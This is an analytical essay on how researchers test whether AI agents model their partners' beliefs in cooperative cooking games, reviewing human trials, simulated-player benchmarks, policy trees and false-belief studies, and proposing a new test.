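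On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they averaged 45 per cent on the belief questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the first figure requires three successes in a row. The model listed as Gemini-Pro, for example, completed 6.7 per cent of single attempts and got 63.3 per cent of the questions right. If we require three successes for both, the gap is still large, at 0 versus 37.5 per cent.

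But it depends on the choice of tasks. The program that generated the hard tasks drew most of its examples from tasks that models had failed to complete. On the standard tasks, which used slightly fewer such examples, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39.2 per cent of single attempts but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly. It could often complete these tasks without being able to report what the other agents knew.

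Decrypto gives a simpler example of a belief that should have changed an action. Lupu and colleagues asked the model playing Alice to predict Eve's guess after it had chosen its hints. Nearly all the models predicted that Eve would work out the code on almost every turn, but she did so only about half the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. If Alice really expected Eve to succeed, she should have chosen different hints.

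The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which outperformed newer reasoning models. The other models seemed to assume that Eve knew the keywords because they themselves did, and reminding them that she didn't made no difference. Ghrear and colleagues gave a similar explanation for three-year-olds' failures in false-belief tests.

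## Human partners

A program that plays the partner usually cooks the same way in its tenth game as in its first. A person learns the kitchen, works out what the agent tends to do, plans around it and eventually gets tired. If the agent fails to bring a plate, the person fetches one. A team's score can therefore rise from game to game even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Whose improvement it is

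Carroll and colleagues noticed this in 2019, when people learned to keep out of the way of self-play agents that wouldn't leave their route. To see how much it can distort a comparison, suppose that one group of people plays three games with a scripted agent, and another group plays three games with an agent that models its partner:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 120 | 150 | 160 |
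| Agent that models its partner | 140 | 155 | 160 |

Newcomers and their agent deliver one more soup when the agent has a partner model, but this advantage disappears by the third game because people have learned to work around the script. A researcher who reports only each person's best game would therefore find no difference between the agents.

The second group's 20-point improvement could come from the people, the agent or both. To find out, researchers could erase the agent's memory before every game for half of the participants. If teams improve by 15 points when the memory is erased and by 20 when it is kept, the agent's memory accounts for about 5 points of the improvement.

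The score also doesn't show whether the person had to run around the kitchen twice to save a soup, so researchers need to record who did which jobs.

### Planners with people in 2020

The human trial by Lim and colleagues had 111 participants. Of these, 27 played with a planner that ignored its partner's intentions, 28 played with one that inferred them, and the other 56 played in pairs. Everyone played five maps in random order, for 500 steps each. The human pairs had to play without talking, gesturing or making eye contact, since the planners couldn't communicate either.

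As mentioned earlier, teams scored about 122 points more per map with the inferring planner (95 per cent confidence interval 70 to 174). Lim and colleagues also made the same replacement with programs as partners:

| Partner | Gain from replacing the basic planner with the inferring one |
|---|---|
| Basic planner | 27 |
| Inferring planner | 61 |
| Person | 122 |

The inferring planner followed the same procedure in all three cases, but its advantage was more than four times as large with people as with the basic planner. People may have made better use of a partner that left them the jobs they were closest to. Some of the difference could also be luck, because different people played with each planner.

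Inference helped most in two open kitchens with long distances between jobs, and in a winding kitchen where walking took longer. Lim and colleagues suggest that inference stopped the cooks from both making the same long trip. They also expected a large benefit on two maps that gave each cook different advantages, but did not find one.

However, the benefit is relative to the score of two basic planners on the same map. The three maps with the largest benefits also had the lowest planner scores, at 131, 200 and 420 points, compared with 690 and 998 on the other two. A gain of 122 points would be 93 per cent of 131 but only 12 per cent of 998. The relative figures therefore don't show that inference earned more points on the maps with long distances.

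The human pairs scored highest. In the winding kitchen, some pairs discovered that one cook could chop an onion and the other could pick it up from the far side of the chopping board. This took four steps, compared with eight for one cook doing everything, and neither planner could learn a method like this.

### Switching off the partner model

Lim and colleagues' two planners differed in both their inferences and their rule for leaving jobs to the closer cook. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using an agent whose partner model they could switch off. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind ProAgent.) The agent used GPT-4o mini, now an old model.

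The kitchen is a ring similar to Counter Circuit, and the clock keeps running while the model generates a response. The cooks make three kinds of burger worth 15, 20 or 25 points, and lose 10 points for a wrong burger or a missed order. Beef catches fire if it is left in the pan too long. The burgers share ingredients, so a cook who picks up bread could be making any of them.

A finite-state machine, a program that switches between fixed behaviours as the kitchen changes, controls most of the agent's cooking. By default, it works on the order with the least time left. Every 25 steps, the language model can override it, for instance to put out a fire.

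The theory-of-mind module runs every 75 steps. It gives the language model the game history and prompts it to write a note of up to 100 words on what the person tends to do and how the agent should adjust. One note described a person who prioritised urgent orders and liked to prepare bread first. The agent includes the latest note in its other prompts. Each game lasts 500 steps and so produces only about six notes. With the module off, the agent still cooks, reads messages and reviews its own play.

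Zhang and colleagues first tested the agent with a rule-based partner. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, over ten games in each condition. They call this a significant improvement, but a t-test based on their published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.12.

They then recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68, after excluding those who had played passively or hadn't finished. Each person belonged to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. People sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons, such as "We need" followed by an ingredient, while the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Everyone played three games with each version of the agent. The versions appeared in different colours, and the participants didn't know how they otherwise differed.

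The table shows the average of each person's best score with each version, and the average agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "I feel the agent understands me".

| Who could send messages | Score, module off | Score, module on | Felt understood, module off | Felt understood, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
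| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

The module made practically no difference to people's best scores, which averaged 171.5 without it and 171.3 with it across all 68 people. If we assume that a person's scores with the two versions were unrelated, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +8 points. This is good evidence that the module added less to people's best games than the value of the burger worth the fewest points. But it may have helped more in their first games, which are usually not their best.

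Messages seem to have lowered scores overall. The group without messages averaged about 15 points more than the group in which both the person and the agent could send them, and Zhang and colleagues report a significant effect of communication on the score. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They said that clicking the buttons distracted them from cooking, and most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them. Some, though, said the messages had saved them from doing jobs that the agent was already handling.

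### When score and impression disagree

Zhang and colleagues report that people felt better understood when the module was on (p < 0.001), although the effect was small. People also felt they understood the agent slightly better. So the module seems to have improved people's impression of the agent but not the team's score.

The evidence about people's impressions of the agent is weaker than the p-value suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that people in every group felt better understood by the agent with the module, but their own table shows the reverse for the group where only the person could send messages. Averaged over everyone, the ratings with and without the module differ by less than 0.1 points, which looks too small for the effect they report. If that group's two figures are swapped in the table by mistake, the difference would be 0.28 points, which fits better. They also write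 that the module made the game seem easier in two groups, but people in both groups agreed slightly less that it was easy to score high when the agent had the module.

If the effect is real, there are three possible explanations for the unchanged score. The finite-state machine may have been so competent that knowing the partner could add little. The six short notes may have contained too little useful information. Or the module may have helped the agent while people did slightly less. The agent's share of the essential jobs rose by about two percentage points with the module on, but this small rise could mean either that people relaxed or that the agent got to some jobs first.

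People's impressions of an agent are evidence of how its behaviour looks to them, but a high rating is poor evidence of theory of mind. Participants mostly said they felt understood when the agent did jobs that complemented theirs and didn't repeat work they had already done, which an agent following a fixed rule can also do. Most people noticed some difference between the two versions of the agent, but they couldn't reliably tell which one understood them better.

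Participants' opinions of an agent are much better evidence than the game score of whether they would want to cook with it again. A person may prefer a slower agent that stays out of the way to a faster one that needs constant attention, and the score doesn't measure that preference. Asking for a direct comparison helps. In *CooT* (2025), participants ranked all the agents they had played with from best to worst after each round. Ranking prevents a generous participant from giving every agent the same high rating, but it requires people to remember the earlier agents.

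### Agents that can keep up

Human trials favour agents that respond quickly. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a trial with 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game. The researchers left out ProAgent because it queries the language model before each action, which would have made people wait too long. The language model behind their own agent's decision tree had finished its reasoning before anyone started playing. The trial can therefore show whether people play well with the tree, but not whether a language model can work out what a person is doing during a game.

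The volunteers received a fixed payment regardless of their score, while Zhang and colleagues paid bonuses to the best players in each group. Bonuses give players a stronger reason to correct the agent's mistakes, so the same agent may look better in a trial that offers them.

In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the team behind the 2024 trial, measured how slow thinking affects scores. They had various language models cook alone in a real-time version of Counter Circuit, for 20 games each. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters mostly responded quickly but chose useless actions. Reasoning models such as o3-mini took so long to think that they scored lower than many of the smaller models. Some capable but slow models finished below zero because they lost points for missed orders. A simple finite-state machine outscored all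 the language models.

The team's solution, DPT-Agent, works much like the 2024 agent. A finite-state machine keeps the agent cooking while, in the background, a language model writes beliefs about the person and guidelines for the agent. The model then turns these beliefs and guidelines into short pieces of code that change the machine's rules. The name refers to dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

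Zhang and colleagues report that DPT-Agent earned higher scores and better ratings with people than other language-model agents did, and they credit this partly to its theory-of-mind module. But DPT-Agent is built around a finite-state machine, and a finite-state machine with no language model had already outperformed the models that chose their own actions. DPT-Agent should therefore have a large advantage even without modeling its partner. Crediting the module would require comparing DPT-Agent with and without it. A comparison of this kind in the 2024 trial showed no gain in score.

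### Simulated players with personalities

Since human trials are slow and expensive, *CollabBench* (2026) uses a language model to simulate people with different personalities. Its researchers started from the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes personality by five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They had several language models play with low, medium or high levels of each trait, grouped similar stretches of play, and had a language model summarise each group as a player profile.

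Another model then scored each profile on whether it led to consistent play, deducting points if a player's reasoning didn't fit the personality or its actions didn't fit the reasoning. The researchers kept the best profiles. One of the resulting players hesitates and checks everything twice, while another delivers soups without waiting for anyone.

The benchmark has 15 profiles for each of the five standard kitchens, all played by DeepSeek-V3.1. The tested models play through ProAgent's harness, with an added action for sending messages.

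Besides the game score, the benchmark measures three aspects of how the agent treats its partner: helpfulness, trustfulness (mainly whether it responds to requests and shares news promptly) and empathy. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also the judge. It divides each game into windows of three actions and deducts up to three points for each fault it finds. The final rating for each aspect is

S = 5 − 0.8 × V/n − 0.8 × G − P

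where V is the number of faults, n is the number of windows and G is the most points lost in any one window. P is a penalty of up to 2 points for agents that send messages in fewer than 15 per cent of their decisions. Ratings can't fall below 0.

The worst moment has a large effect on the score. In a game with ten windows and enough messages, an agent with one minor fault in every window scores 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4, while an agent with a single serious fault scores 5 − 0.08 − 2.4 = 2.52. People may well remember one serious fault better than ten minor ones, but the researchers chose the weights.

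These are the results for the kitchens, averaged over both starting positions:

| Agent | Score | Helpfulness | Trustfulness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 136.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 136.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 124.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 100.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2, informed about its partner | 139.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

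All the models did poorly on helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched or beat GPT-5.2 on every measure, but it may have had an advantage because the partner and the judge were the same model. The trained Qwen had practised with simulated players and received rewards both for soups and for treating its partner well.

COLE, a small network trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, averaged 135.2 points with the same simulated players, about as many as GPT-5.2, so a good score required neither language nor a partner model.

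The last row of the table comes close to measuring how much it helps to know the partner. This version of GPT-5.2 received its partner's profile and latest reasoning, message and action. All three ratings rose considerably, though the model had also received guidance on what the judge was looking for. The score rose by just 3 points, which could easily be chance. As in the 2024 trial, information about the partner seems to have affected how the agent treated its partner more than it affected the number of soups.

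Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, was the one clear exception. The average score there rose from 86 to 126, equivalent to two more soups. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for its being the largest among five kitchens. In one recorded game there, an uninformed agent filled the shared counter with onions and left no room for the dish its partner needed. An agent with information about what its partner is waiting for can avoid this.

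### Whether simulated players behave like people

*CollabBench* checks that its simulated players are varied and that a second language model playing the same profiles produces similar patterns of scores. It also argues that the players are realistic because the results match intuition. For example, teams with hesitant players score lower. None of these checks compares the simulated players with recordings of real players.

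The results from Cramped Room give some reason for doubt. GPT-5.2 averaged only 43 points there with the simulated players, while the much older GPT-4-turbo scored 160 with human proxies in Agashe and colleagues' tests. The simulated players could cook in that room, since COLE averaged 119 with them. Perhaps the two language models kept blocking each other in the narrow space. A real person would probably have found a way around after a few collisions.

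Simulated players may also be weaker cooks than people in complicated kitchens. For a 2025 benchmark, Sun and colleagues made their own version of the game and had ten people complete tasks at six levels of difficulty. The people performed almost perfectly at every level, while GPT-4o, the best model tested, got worse as the tasks became harder.

The judge's ratings have more support, since they correlated well with human ratings (coefficients of 0.74 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.1). But this check used a household game in which two players search for objects and put them away. The human raters were also assessing games played by simulated players, rather than reporting how they felt about their own partner.

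*CollabBench* includes a trial with 15 real people, but it too used the household game. Each person played with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained only to finish quickly, and one also trained to treat its partner well. We can compare the results with those from simulated players:

| Version | Steps with simulated players | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3 | Slowest |
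| Trained for speed | 56.5 | Significantly faster than the original, but "cold" |
| Trained for speed and good treatment | 67.6 | Significantly faster than the original, with the best ratings |

With both people and simulated players, training made the agent faster, and rewarding it for treating its partner well improved its ratings. With simulated players, the agent trained with this reward needed 11 more steps than the one trained only for speed. The researchers found no serious loss of speed with people, but 15 participants are too few to tell whether the slowdown disappears.

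Communication may be the biggest difference between simulated and human partners in a kitchen. A simulated player uses one game step to send a message, while a person has to take a hand off the controls and find the right button, and the beef can burn in the meantime. The benchmark lowers an agent's ratings if it seldom sends messages, but people in the 2024 trial found messages distracting, and the group without them scored highest. An agent trained to suit simulated players could therefore easily annoy a human partner.

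Researchers can use simulated players to choose which agents to test in a human trial if those players produce the same ranking of agents as people do, even if they don't behave exactly like people. To check this, researchers could have people play with the same agents in the same kitchens and compare the two rankings, separately for scores and for ratings. They should also compare the first game with later ones, because people learn from earlier games and a simulated player that starts afresh each time does not.

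## Telling theory of mind from scripted competence

Human partners judge an agent by what it does, and the game score depends on the same moves. Neither shows directly whether the agent represents what its partner believes. We can set out the problem as an argument:

1. The evidence about an agent consists of its moves.
2. A test covers a finite set of kitchen situations, and a list of rules can give a good move in each of them.
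3. A cook that follows such a list doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs.
4. So good moves in those situations don't show that an agent represents beliefs.

The list in step 2 can be short. Suppose a kitchen has one pot, and we ignore where the cooks are standing and leave the walking to a route-finder. Each of the two cooks is holding nothing, an onion, a dish or a soup. The pot contains zero, one or two onions, is cooking, or has a finished soup. That makes 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 situations. Adding the partner's last job, which is one of six or none, makes 560, and a programmer could still write down a move for each.

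An agent that makes good moves may have a theory of mind, but the moves alone can't establish that it does.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers often have more evidence than an agent's moves. Mon-Williams and colleagues could read a partner's speed from a trained agent's memory. They also trained agents that saw only their own tile and what they were holding, and so never saw their partner. With new partners of varying reliability, these agents delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for similar agents that had trained with only one partner. An agent can apparently cope with different partners using only signs of how the work is going. But looking inside an agent helps identify theory of mind only if researchers look for a record of the partner's beliefs, not just its speed.

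Another reply is that rules fail outside the situations they cover. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an early example. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many standard stories of this kind but failed when small changes like this removed the false belief. Such a failure is good evidence of a narrow rule, but a pass is weaker evidence because it rules out only the rules that would have failed.

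The third reply is that a compact model explains an agent's behaviour better than a long list of rules. Suppose a partner can find out in five ways that a pot is empty, and that knowing this affects six of its decisions. A list with one rule for each combination needs 5 × 6 = 30 rules. An agent that tracks what the partner believes is in the pot needs only 5 + 6 = 11 connections, five into that belief and six out of it. An agent that has practised only a few of the 30 combinations and gets the rest right probably has something like the compact model.

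However, a few correct choices don't show that a language model has a complete picture of what others believe. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models read about people who move objects around a house, sometimes while others are out of the room. They asked where a particular person would look for an object and, separately, what everyone believed about all the objects. The small model Qwen3.5-4B named the right place at 145 of 218 moments, but its list of beliefs contained an error every time. *OmniToM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.3 70B, which answered questions about a moved shirt correctly but made mistakes when listing the characters' beliefs.

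The last reply is that a deployer may need the agent only to succeed, and so have little reason to care how it decides. Yin and colleagues tested three scripts on 43 household tasks in which agents work together. The script that started from the partner's beliefs completed 42 tasks, which was 29 more than the script that started from the true state of the house (13) but only 3 more than the script that explored first (39).

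This reply is reasonable, but it answers a different question. It also depends on the deployer's kitchen resembling the test. If the kitchen is different, the deployer can't predict whether the agent will succeed again without knowing why it succeeded in the test.

### A cook written as rules

The agent in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* is unusually helpful here because we can read its whole policy. GPT-4o writes the policy as follows:

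1. It receives the rules of the game, the possible macro-actions and a few example scenes. It writes a set of if-then rules that predict the partner's current job, and another set that chooses the agent's own job.
2. It translates both sets into a short Python program.
3. The program plays with a practice partner. The researchers keep it if it scores at least as well as the best version so far, and otherwise return to that version.
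4. GPT-4o reads a record of the game, picks the one rule that seems to do the most damage, and proposes a change to it.

The process ends after ten rounds, and the program then plays without consulting a language model. Ordinary code finds the route to the pot or dispenser, as in ProAgent. The finished tree cut decision time by 97 per cent compared with the average of ProAgent and *CausalPlan*.

The researchers tested the tree with six kinds of partner, including self-play agents and an imitator of human play, always leaving out the one it had practised with. They also tested three reduced versions. In the first, GPT-4o wrote the partner predictions, but the rules for the agent's own job didn't use them. The second had no partner predictions, and the third skipped the rounds of refinement. These are the average scores over both starting positions, calculated from the published results. COLE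 had the highest average of the trained networks.

| Layout | Full tree | Predictions written but unused | No predictions | No refinement | ProAgent | COLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 176 | 167 | 162 | 170 | 154 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 169 | 155 | 151 | 147 | 147 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 112 | 106 | 102 | 107 | 86 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 262 | 251 | 243 | 243 | 169 |
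| Forced Coordination | 49 | 55 | 47 | 51 | 45 | 41 |
| Average | 154 | 155 | 145 | 142 | 142 | 119 |

The reported gain of 35.4 per cent is over the average of eight other agents, some of which are weak. The gain over ProAgent is 8 per cent, or about half a soup per game.

Without refinement, the tree's rules, all written before the first game, scored the same as ProAgent, which consults a language model throughout. The refined tree's lead therefore seems to come from practising in the same kitchen, which ProAgent hadn't done. Comparing the unrefined tree with ProAgent is close to replacing the language model with a simple chooser inside the same harness, although the two agents used different code to carry out their choices.

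Removing the partner predictions altogether lowered the average score by 8.5 points. But when GPT-4o wrote the predictions and the agent then ignored them, the average was slightly higher than for the full tree. With these partners, the predictions seem to have helped GPT-4o write better rules, much as thinking aloud might, but to have been of no further use during the game. The control suggested earlier for ProAgent, an equally long note about something else, would test this too.

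The results were different with people. In the trial with 20 volunteers, the full tree had the highest average in all five layouts, followed by the version with unused predictions and then the version with none. If the three versions were equally good and the layouts independent, the full tree would have a 1 in 243 (1/3⁵) chance of coming first in all five. The researchers suggest that the trained partners' actions may be harder to interpret than people's. That is plausible, but they assigned the volunteers to particular layouts, so each average may come from only a few people.

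### Script, partner model or both

The researchers print the tree they refined in Cramped Room, where its score with the practice partner rose from 160 to 187. Its predictions depend mostly on what the partner is holding. It predicts that a partner with an onion will put it in a pot, one with a dish will fill it, and one with a soup will deliver it. If the partner's hands are empty, the tree usually predicts that the partner will fetch an onion. It predicts that the partner will fetch a dish if the partner has just delivered a soup, or in most cases when a soup is ready and no pot needs onions.

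The tree rarely uses these predictions. Some of the printed rules overlap, but if the program follows the first one that fits, a prediction matters only when the agent's hands are empty, every pot is full and a soup is ready. In that case, the agent fetches an onion for the next soup if the tree has predicted that the partner will fetch or fill a dish. Otherwise it fetches a dish.

In our earlier example, two cooks are carrying onions to a pot that has room for only one more onion. The tree correctly predicts that the partner will put its onion in the pot. But the tree's rule is that a cook with an onion should put it in any pot that isn't full, so its own cook heads for the same pot. The tree couldn't apply the rule "let the closer cook go first" because its description of the kitchen leaves out the cooks' positions.

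We could remove the predictions without changing a single move. Let x be the description of the kitchen, including the partner's last job. The tree chooses

action = A(x, P(x))

where P predicts the partner's job and A chooses the agent's own. Since P(x) depends only on x, we can replace each prediction with the conditions that produce it. For example, "if the partner will fill a dish" becomes "if the partner is holding a dish". The new program never mentions what the partner will do, yet it plays exactly the same game.

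The same replacement works for any deterministic program, including one that represents beliefs in great detail, so it doesn't show that the original tree has no partner model. The original tree differs in how it is organised, which lets researchers compare its predictions with what the partner does, correct them separately, or change one to see whether the agent's choice changes.

The tree is therefore both a script, because its rules are the same for every partner, and a crude partner model, because it represents how a typical cook behaves. It doesn't learn a particular partner's habits. It also can't record what a partner has seen, so it can't attribute a false belief to anyone.

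The tree's rules can also work in new situations. When the researchers tested unchanged trees on other layouts, several scored about as well as trees made for those layouts, though transfer was weaker with Forced Coordination. A rule such as "if you have soup, deliver it" works in any kitchen. A test meant to expose a script must therefore use a new situation in which the partner's beliefs affect the best move, not just a new layout.

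### A theory that works in both directions

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, psychologists Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard than good behaviour. They argue that a theory of mind should be a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model should be *coherent*, so that beliefs, desires and costs combine systematically to predict actions. It should be *abstract* enough to apply to situations that look different. It should also be *consistent*, so that the same model is used to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. It doesn't have to be human-like or even correct.

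The coherence test used a simple world with two containers. A character such as Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

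GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that combined all three factors. However, the test was not very demanding, because always answering "the box" would match that model in 23 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires (85 per cent). Jason crosses the room to the basket only if he likes just one fruit, thinks the box contains only the other, and thinks the basket contains the one he likes. GPT-4o agreed with the full model more closely than with the "always the box" rule, so it must have predicted at least some of the trips to the basket.

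Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the containers with films. The character can watch a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, so an abstract model should give matching answers. They also gave GPT-4o the character's action and asked it to infer the beliefs, the desires or both. The table shows the correlation between its answers in the two worlds.

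| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over well. To test consistency, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states GPT-4o should have inferred, given its own predictions of actions. They also ran a more lenient check, feeding GPT-4o's inferences back to it to see whether it would predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both worlds.

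These results are good evidence that GPT-4o didn't use one general model for all the questions. But Muchovej and colleagues go too far when they call its predictions and inferences unrelated, because the two can be related without matching perfectly. The two worlds may also differ enough that even a perfect model would give different answers. For example, someone who likes both fruits might walk 50 steps for a better selection but not wait another 85 minutes for a film.

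GPT-4o is also an old model. Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version, in November 2024, so we can infer little from their conclusion about the language models that control cooks today. GPT-4o did write the policy tree, which scored well, so a model that fails these tests can evidently still write a good policy for a cook.

The method applies to cooking games better than the conclusion does. Researchers could tell an agent what its partner wants and has seen, and ask what the partner will do. They could then show it the partner's action and ask what the partner wants. If the agent says that a partner walking east wants a dish, it should also predict that a partner who wants a dish will walk east. To test for abstraction, they could turn the kitchen into a workshop with the same map and rules, and check whether the answers stay the same.

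Results for newer models are mixed. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create beliefs in characters by moving objects and directing the characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of tasks and was the only model to outperform people, but its success depended more than people's did on the story's setting, such as a hospital or a hotel, which is a weakness in abstraction. Some of the tasks also have a simple recipe. To make Anne wrongly believe that a clock is in the kitchen, the model can show her the clock there, send her out and then move it.

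Yin and colleagues tested more recent models on scheduling meetings. Some people miss a change to a colleague's calendar, and the model has to propose the best schedule for each person, given what that person knows. In 466 of 485 cases, the best schedule given the true calendars was also the best from that person's point of view. A planner that ignored everyone's beliefs could therefore have scored 96 per cent, much like the rule "always say the box". Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all 19 of the remaining cases right, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got 10. An overall score would have hidden most of this difference.

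### Four interventions

Researchers can create revealing cases by changing one thing at a time. The table compares three hypotheses about a cook that plays well. It may follow a *task rule*, which depends only on the state of the kitchen. It may use *behaviour prediction*, learning what this partner tends to do. Or it may use *belief attribution*, working out what the partner thinks is true and what the partner will therefore do. The table's predictions follow from these definitions and are not taken from any published study.

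| Intervention | Task rule | Behaviour prediction | Belief attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only what the partner has seen | Same move | Same move until the partner's own moves reveal a difference | Different move at once, if the belief matters |
| Change only the partner's habits | Same move in the same kitchen state | Different move once the agent has seen the new habit | Different move once the agent has seen the new habit |
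| Replace the partner model with equal computation about something else | Same score | Lower score when partners have different habits | Lower score, especially when partners have missed something |
| Replace the agent with a scripted cook in the same harness | Script scores as well | Script scores lower when partners have different habits | Script scores lower when partners have missed something |

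Existing studies cover the habits row best, if we count abilities as habits. When Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped a partner mid-game, the agent changed the work it assigned. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol gradually learned which recipes its partner could make. Both results are evidence against a pure task rule, but they don't distinguish between the other two hypotheses, which make the same prediction.

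The computation row has a partial result. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiments, voting over three answers did at least as well as prompting the agent to think about its partner, as we would expect if the agent followed a task rule. ToM2Vec had no matching control. The timer experiment in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* doesn't provide a result for this row either, because the agent kept its partner model.

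For the last row, the policy tree without refinement is a scripted cook that matches ProAgent, though the two used different harnesses. Other obvious scripts remain untested, including a cook that always gives way when both cooks want the same tile.

Belief attribution makes a prediction that neither rival shares only in the row about what the partner has seen. None of the cooking studies discussed here has tested that prediction on an agent that was cooking at the time. In the cupboard test, an onlooker answered questions. Yang and colleagues hid the partner from the agent but measured how well the agent tracked the partner's position and actions. The household tasks of Yin and colleagues come closest, since some of the people in them have outdated beliefs.

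### The missing soup

To fill that row, a researcher could use a kitchen with two pots of finished soup. The partner is a program that remembers what it last saw in each pot and goes to the nearest soup it remembers. It leaves through a door to fetch a dish from the next room, where it can see the pots through an open hatch. The left pot is closer to the door. While the partner is away, the game removes the soup from the left pot and closes the hatch.

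The test has two versions. In one, the soup disappears just before the hatch closes, so the partner sees it go. In the other, it disappears just after. By the time the agent has to act, everything in view is the same in both versions, and the partner has made the same moves. The hatch is closed, the left pot is empty, the right pot has a soup, and the partner is behind the door with a dish.

The agent can serve the right-hand soup itself or start a new one in the left pot. A partner who saw the soup disappear will go to the right pot and serve the soup there. A partner who missed it will go left, and by the time it reaches the other pot, the order will have expired. Suppose a served soup is worth 20 points and getting a new one started is worth 10:

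| Agent's choice | Partner saw the removal | Partner missed it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the right-hand soup | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always start a new soup | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Choose by what the partner believes | 30 | 20 | 25 |

An agent that follows a fixed task rule averages 20 points whichever choice it makes. An agent that predicts the partner's behaviour from habits and past moves also averages 20, because these are the same in both versions and lead to the same prediction. Only an agent that considers what the partner saw can average 25.

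The agent must choose its action before the partner comes through the door. If the partner has already stepped left, the agent could infer its goal from that step, as in the earlier example with onions and dishes, without considering what the partner knows. The cooks also shouldn't be able to send messages. Otherwise, an agent could always announce that the soup is gone, which would work equally well with both partners.

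Researchers should run both versions from the same random seed and compare the agent's choices within each pair. An agent that chooses at random will switch in the right direction just as often as in the wrong one. Suppose in 100 pairs the agent makes the better choice in both versions 30 times, the worse choice in both 10 times, and the same choice in both 60 times. If it were switching at random, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

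An agent could still pass by following the rule "if the soup disappeared while the hatch was closed, serve the other one", or the more general rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To test for this, researchers can wait until the hatch has closed and then send the partner a message that the left soup is gone. The partner last saw a soup in the left pot but now believes it is gone, so an agent that relies on the last-seen rule will wrongly expect the partner to go to the left pot. The partner's program would need to update its memory from such messages.

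In another variation, the partner is falsely told that the left soup is gone, so it will walk past that soup to the right pot. The researcher can also change the decision that depends on the belief, for instance by giving the partner an onion to put in whichever pot it thinks is empty. If the agent responds correctly to combinations it hasn't practised, it is much less likely to be relying on a list of separate rules.
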